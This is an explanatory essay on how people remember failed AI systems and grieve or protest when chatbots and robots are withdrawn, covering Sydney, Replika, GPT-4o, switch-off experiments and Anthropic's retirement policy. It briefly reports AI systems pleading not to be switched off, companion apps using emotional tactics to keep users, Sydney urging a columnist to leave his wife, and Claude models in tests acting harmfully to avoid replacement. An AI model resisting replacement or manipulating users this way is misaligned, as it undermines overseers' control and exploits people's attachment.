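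People tell the story of IBM Watson as a management failure. In a 2019 headline, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum wrote that Watson had "overpromised and underdelivered", which is a complaint about salesmanship. The story is normally about what IBM promised, bought and sold. Watson had a name, a voice and a moment of television fame, so people evidently don't always remember a system as a humanlike character, even if it started out as one.

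### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users discovered that its internal code name was Sydney, and that in long conversations it could become argumentative, threatening or affectionate. Over two hours, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft explained that very long chats could confuse the model and produce a tone the company had not intended. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that their conversation was "part of the learning process". Within days Microsoft limited each chat to five turns.

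People remember Sydney in different ways. Roose told the story as a warning about how such systems could influence people, while critics of Microsoft use it as an example of a company releasing something it didn't understand. Some users saw Sydney as a character whom Microsoft had "lobotomised", and they missed it, as other users have missed companions that their makers changed or withdrew. Most versions of the story present Sydney as the speaker and mention Microsoft only when it switches the behaviour off.

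Whether a failed system talked to people does not fully explain how they remember it. Sydney talked to people and is remembered as a character, while Watson Health didn't and is remembered as a corporate failure, but Tay also talked to people and became mainly a joke. The cases differ in other ways too. Tay left behind posts that almost nobody wanted to defend, Sydney produced long and strangely personal conversations, and Watson Health declined over years without a single memorable incident. Three cases are too few to tell which difference mattered. Even when a system is the subject of the story, people don't necessarily hold it legally or morally responsible.

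### How promoters use earlier failures

Sociologists who study expectations offer an explanation for the way companies retell failures. Mads Borup, Nik Brown and two colleagues set out this approach in a 2006 article, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. They argue that promises about a technology attract funders, staff and partners, who then have reasons to keep the technology going. Modest promises attract less support, so promoters tend to promise a lot, and disappointment is common.

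Anyone promoting a new AI system has to deal with people's memories of the last one. Brown and Mike Michael argued in 2003 that people build new expectations partly from their memories of old ones. A promoter can present a failure as a lesson already learned, or blame it on older technology that has little to do with the new system. Critics can use the same failure as proof that the promises never come true.

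Microsoft's Satya Nadella took the first approach when he said Tay had greatly influenced how the company develops AI. Scott did the same with Sydney while it was still misbehaving. IBM had a harder choice because the Watson name reminded people of both a triumph and a disappointment. It kept the name and launched an AI platform called watsonx in 2023.

Someone selling a medical chatbot today can correctly say that Watson for Oncology was a different technology. That doesn't answer the complaint that IBM promised too much, or show that hospitals will find the new product easier to use. Failures can stop counting as AI in this way, much as successes do once they become familiar.

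A self-serving account of a failure can still be true, and Microsoft may have learned a good deal from Tay. The sociologists' argument comes largely from case studies of other technologies, such as transplanting animal organs into people, so applying it to these three systems is a matter of interpretation. But experiments by Reich and her co-authors suggest why saying "we learned from it" might reassure people. If people avoid machines partly because they think machines can't learn from mistakes, a story about learning addresses that concern, even when it was the company that learned and the chatbot was switched off.

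## What happens when an AI system people know is switched off or withdrawn?

When an experimenter tells people to switch off a robot they have just met, they usually do it, though some hesitate or apologise first. If they have a choice and the robot protests, a minority leave it on. Outside the laboratory, some people grieve when a company withdraws a system they know, while others are angry about losing a product they paid for or relied on. Most users say nothing in public, so we don't know how common either reaction is.

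### Robots that ask to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a catlike face. Depending on the participant, the robot suggested good or poor moves and was either polite or pushy about them. Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch it off afterwards, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. Every version of the robot pleaded to stay on, in a voice that slowed down as the participant turned the dial to switch it off.

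All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. On average, they took 34.5 seconds if it had been helpful and polite, 17.7 if it had been polite but played badly, 15.3 if it had been helpful but pushy, and 11.8 if it had been neither helpful nor polite. In a radio report on KAZU (2013), Bartneck recalls that people argued with the robot, telling it they were sorry but it had to be done.

Bartneck and colleagues argue that switching off a robot matters only to people who see it as alive to some degree. But participants in their experiment may also have delayed because they were waiting for the robot to finish speaking or wanted to hear what it would say next. Only eight people met each version of the helpful robot, and the time they took to switch it off varied widely, so the researchers advise caution. Every version pleaded, so the experiment couldn't show whether pleading made a difference.

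Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested 85 people, nearly all of them students, for *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* Each person spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter controlled from another room. A voice over the loudspeaker then said they could switch Nao off if they liked. Nao told 43 of them that it was scared and asked them not to. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object.

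The people who left Nao on gave various reasons. Some wrote that it did not want to be switched off, or that they felt sorry for it. Others were curious about what it would do, worried about making a mistake with the controls, or pointed out that they'd had a choice. So the thirteen may not all have thought they would be wronging the robot by switching it off.

Nobody in the iCat experiment refused to switch the robot off, perhaps because the experimenter told them to do it and didn't offer a choice. Horstmann and colleagues also describe a study in which every participant obeyed an instruction to give a robot the strongest available electric shock, although they showed compassion for it. People seem reluctant to harm a robot, but an instruction seems to overcome that reluctance easily.

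How long people hesitate may be a poor measure of that reluctance. Nao chatted about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. People liked the chatty version better, but they were no more likely to leave it on. Among those who switched Nao off despite its protest, people who had met the task-only version took longer (14.4 seconds against 6.2). The researchers think the sudden emotion clashed with these people's impression of Nao. If so, they hesitated because they were puzzled, which could also explain some of the delay with iCat.

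Some companies have built similar pleas into their products. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes an audit of five AI companion platforms, all of which used emotional tactics when users tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a test with the general population, these kinds of messages kept people talking longer.

### Robovie and the closet

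*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) asked children what they thought about how an experimenter had treated a robot in front of them. Ninety children each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Robovie showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game with them and asked for a hug, which 94 percent gave. An experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in the game and told it to go into the closet because "We aren't in need of you anymore." Robovie protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

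The table shows how many children in each age group gave each answer in the interview that followed.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Interrupting its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was wrong to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| It should be paid if it teaches all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
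| It should be allowed to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| A person can't own it | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

Nearly all the children (98 percent) thought it was wrong to put a person in the closet, and all of them thought it was fine to put a broom there. Robovie came somewhere in between. Most children thought it deserved a fair turn, but only a minority thought it should be paid or allowed to vote, and very few objected to people owning it. This resembles the standing of a dog, which people can buy and sell but may not mistreat.

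The children's answers also depended on who would own the robot. Kahn and colleagues described a world with robots but no humans, visited by aliens, to find out whether children think robots matter apart from their use to humans. In this case, 72 percent said it would be wrong for the aliens to make Robovie their servant, and 79 percent said it would be wrong to crush it for recycling. But children may also side with anyone aliens capture.

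It is unclear how much of this came from Robovie's protests, because every child heard them. The children might have judged a silent Robovie more like the broom. The 15-year-olds were also much less sympathetic than the younger children, so these children may not have kept their views as adults.

### Replika, Soulmate and AIBO

In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to minors. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere without warning, and overnight the app began answering flirtatious messages with "let's change the subject".

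*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February of that year. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad, and found that 40 linked the sadness to the total loss of the companion, although the app was still running. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and those mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

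Julian De Freitas told reporters that he had noticed users speaking the language of grief rather than of customer complaints, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). The refund figures suggest that many users both grieved and complained. Roleplay was a paid feature, so users could feel rejected by their companions and also want their money back.

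A survey of 120 Replika users in the same paper separates the two reactions better. Participants imagined that their Replika companion, favourite app, car, pet and several other things no longer existed. They expected to be as disappointed about losing their favourite app as about losing Replika (75 out of 100 for both). But they expected to mourn Replika more than anything else on the list except a pet (64 against 75 for the pet). The losses were hypothetical, and the participants were probably more attached than most users because the researchers recruited them from Replika's official forums with the help of its chief executive.

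The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023. A user called Mike told the communication researcher Jaime Banks that he felt he was losing the love of his life, a chatbot named Anne, and hoped she could come back. Today Headline's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* recounts that users found out a few days before the closure, which gave them time to say goodbye.

Banks found that some users described the app's closure as a deletion, some as a departure and some as a death. Summarising that work in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) explains that how users coped depended on what they thought the companion was. Those who thought of it as a personality that could move tried to recreate it on another service. Those who thought it existed only in that app mourned it as dead. Users who were equally fond of their companions, and equally convinced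 that their companions had a character, could therefore differ in whether they grieved.

Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, lost their dogs gradually after Sony stopped repairing them in 2014. Owners in Japan later held funerals for the dogs, which In Between Minds' *Abrupt Termination* mentions as an early case of grief over technology. At one Buddhist temple, a priest chanted for rows of AIBOs before a repair firm took them apart to mend others. Japanese temples also hold memorial services for dolls and worn-out sewing needles, so a funeral for an AIBO shows respect and affection but not necessarily a belief that it had a mind.

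An earlier study of AIBO owners' online forums, summarised by Kahn and colleagues, supports this reading. Owners attributed mental states to the robot dog in 60 percent of more than 3,000 posts and treated it as a social being in 59 percent. They gave it moral standing in only 12 percent, for example by saying that it had rights or deserved respect. One owner wrote that he loved his AIBO and considered it part of the family. It seems that owners who loved their AIBO did not often think it had the kind of claim on people that a real dog has.

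### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the menu for most users. At GPT-5's launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

Users protested within hours, many of them under the hashtag #Keep4o. One user wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped them through depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Three days after the removal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back, and it returned as an option for paying users.

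The dispute continued in the autumn, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Wu found that people posted under the hashtag even more around this retirement than in August.

Some people who spoke of GPT-4o as something that could die did not regret losing it. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee called it insufficiently aligned and wrote "I hope it dies soon". Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* reports that a large proportion of users also welcomed the change, praising GPT-5 as more professional and capable.

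Two studies have analysed the #Keep4o posts. Lai collected 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6 percent did both. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote that without 4o "he's not Rui". Another, who had used it as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice "a huge blow".

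Wu's study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to the end of March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common reason was trust or a continuing relationship (37 percent), followed by the model's style or the quality of its answers (31 percent), users' rights (29 percent), and the lack of an equivalent (28 percent). A post could count under two reasons.

### Grief for someone, or anger about a service?

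Lai's data suggest that grief and anger about a service have partly different causes. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights, such as consent or fair treatment (28 percent against 15), but not clearly more likely to use the language of grief. Among posts that said OpenAI had forced or imposed the change, 52 percent used the language of rights, though there were only 31 such posts.

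Replika and ChatGPT users also reacted differently. De Freitas and his colleagues later compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum. Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak* reports that sadness was more prominent among Replika users, while anger and irritation dominated among ChatGPT users. This may be because more Replika users had lost a partner and more ChatGPT users had lost a way of working. In related surveys, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked their closeness to ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about.

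But the same person can feel both, and express both in one message. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart", and then asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model. That request makes sense if a company has taken the friend away and can give it back, though it would be an odd response to a friend's death.

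Public posts may also exaggerate grief, because people who want a company to reverse a decision have a reason to emphasize their suffering. But while the August protest worked within days, people also kept posting after the February retirement, when there was much less hope of success.

### What do companies do when they retire a system?

Companies have mostly acted after users complained. Seven weeks after the change, Luka let people who had joined before February 2023 return to their original Replikas. OpenAI gave users no real notice in August 2025 and about two weeks' notice in 2026. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) concludes that no platform has deliberately designed how users' relationships with chatbots should end.

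There is some evidence that letting users restore an old version reduces their sense of loss but does not remove it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update to their companion. Expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 among those who imagined that the update had made the companion cold and uninterested in them, 39 among those who also read that they could restore the old version, and 8 among those who imagined that the update had changed nothing.

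Anthropic has gone further than most companies, and its policy concerns the models as well as their users. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

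Anthropic gave four reasons for retiring models more gently. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests with invented scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hoped a gentler retirement would give them less reason to do so. The last reason, which Anthropic considered the most speculative, was that models might have morally relevant preferences.

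Anthropic had already held a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were mostly neutral about retirement but included a request for more support for users who had grown attached to it. The company then wrote a standard interview procedure and a support page for these users. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying customers. It also gave the model a newsletter because the model's interview answers had expressed interest in continuing to write.

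One objection is that an interview can't show what a model prefers, or whether it prefers anything, because its answers depend on its training and on how the interviewer words the questions. Another is that retirement interviews and newsletters encourage the public to see a mind in the product, which Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI has warned companies against. The promise to keep the weights is easier to defend, since it costs little and leaves the decision open. But it doesn't help users who miss a model unless the company also lets them talk to it.

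### Why are some systems mourned and others not?

In these cases, people's personal relationship with the system best explains how they reacted to losing it. People who had confided in a companion for months mourned it, whereas few people missed IBM's Watson Health, which the public knew mainly from the news. The relationship also helps explain why users of the same product reacted differently. De Freitas reports that on both the Replika and ChatGPT forums, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its return. People can miss a chatbot without believing it has a mind, just as they can miss a character from a story they helped to make up.

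A stable character seems to matter mainly because people can form a relationship with it. Microsoft's Tay had a vivid character but lasted less than a day, and hardly anyone grieved for it. But people who already have an AI companion can mourn a change in its character even if the software improves. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, users imagined an upgrade that let their companion talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with 600 of them. They agreed the new version was more capable, but their expected mourning was 40 out of 100, compared with 14 when nothing changed.

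Sudden removal is neither necessary nor sufficient for grief. Soulmate's users had a few days' warning, AIBO's owners had years, and GPT-4o's users had two weeks before the final retirement. Antena 3's *„Tremuram, plângeam, respiram greu”*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article, describes a woman in Lisbon who wept after ending a two-year relationship with an AI companion because it had flirted with another AI character in a group chat. It also reports that users posted many distressed messages on Reddit when the companion company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, before they had lost anything.

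In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu on the same day, all equally suddenly. Some users complained about losing o3, a model designed for reasoning, but none of the others inspired a movement on the scale of #Keep4o. GPT-4o was warmer, but it had also been the default for over a year, so far more people had used it. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the reaction was due to its character and how much to its popularity. The suddenness probably does more to explain why users were angry than why they rallied around GPT-4o, since people given no warning or choice have a clear grievance against the company.

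The effect of an organised community is the hardest to judge. On forums, users compare experiences, pick up words such as "lobotomised" and put pressure on companies, all of which could intensify grief as well as publicise it. But researchers usually find mourners through these forums and would be unlikely to notice a system whose users grieved separately and never met, so the known cases of mourning tend to involve a community. The scale of an organised event can also overstate the grief behind it. About 200 people attended a funeral in San Francisco in August 2025 for Claude 3 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model, and for many of them it was at least partly a party.

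The people who post are a tiny share of those affected. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, at a time when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates how common the attachment was, because people who didn't pay couldn't choose the model. Even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people.

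Silence is also hard to interpret. People who didn't post about GPT-4o's withdrawal may not have noticed it, or they may have missed the model badly but expected strangers to laugh at them.
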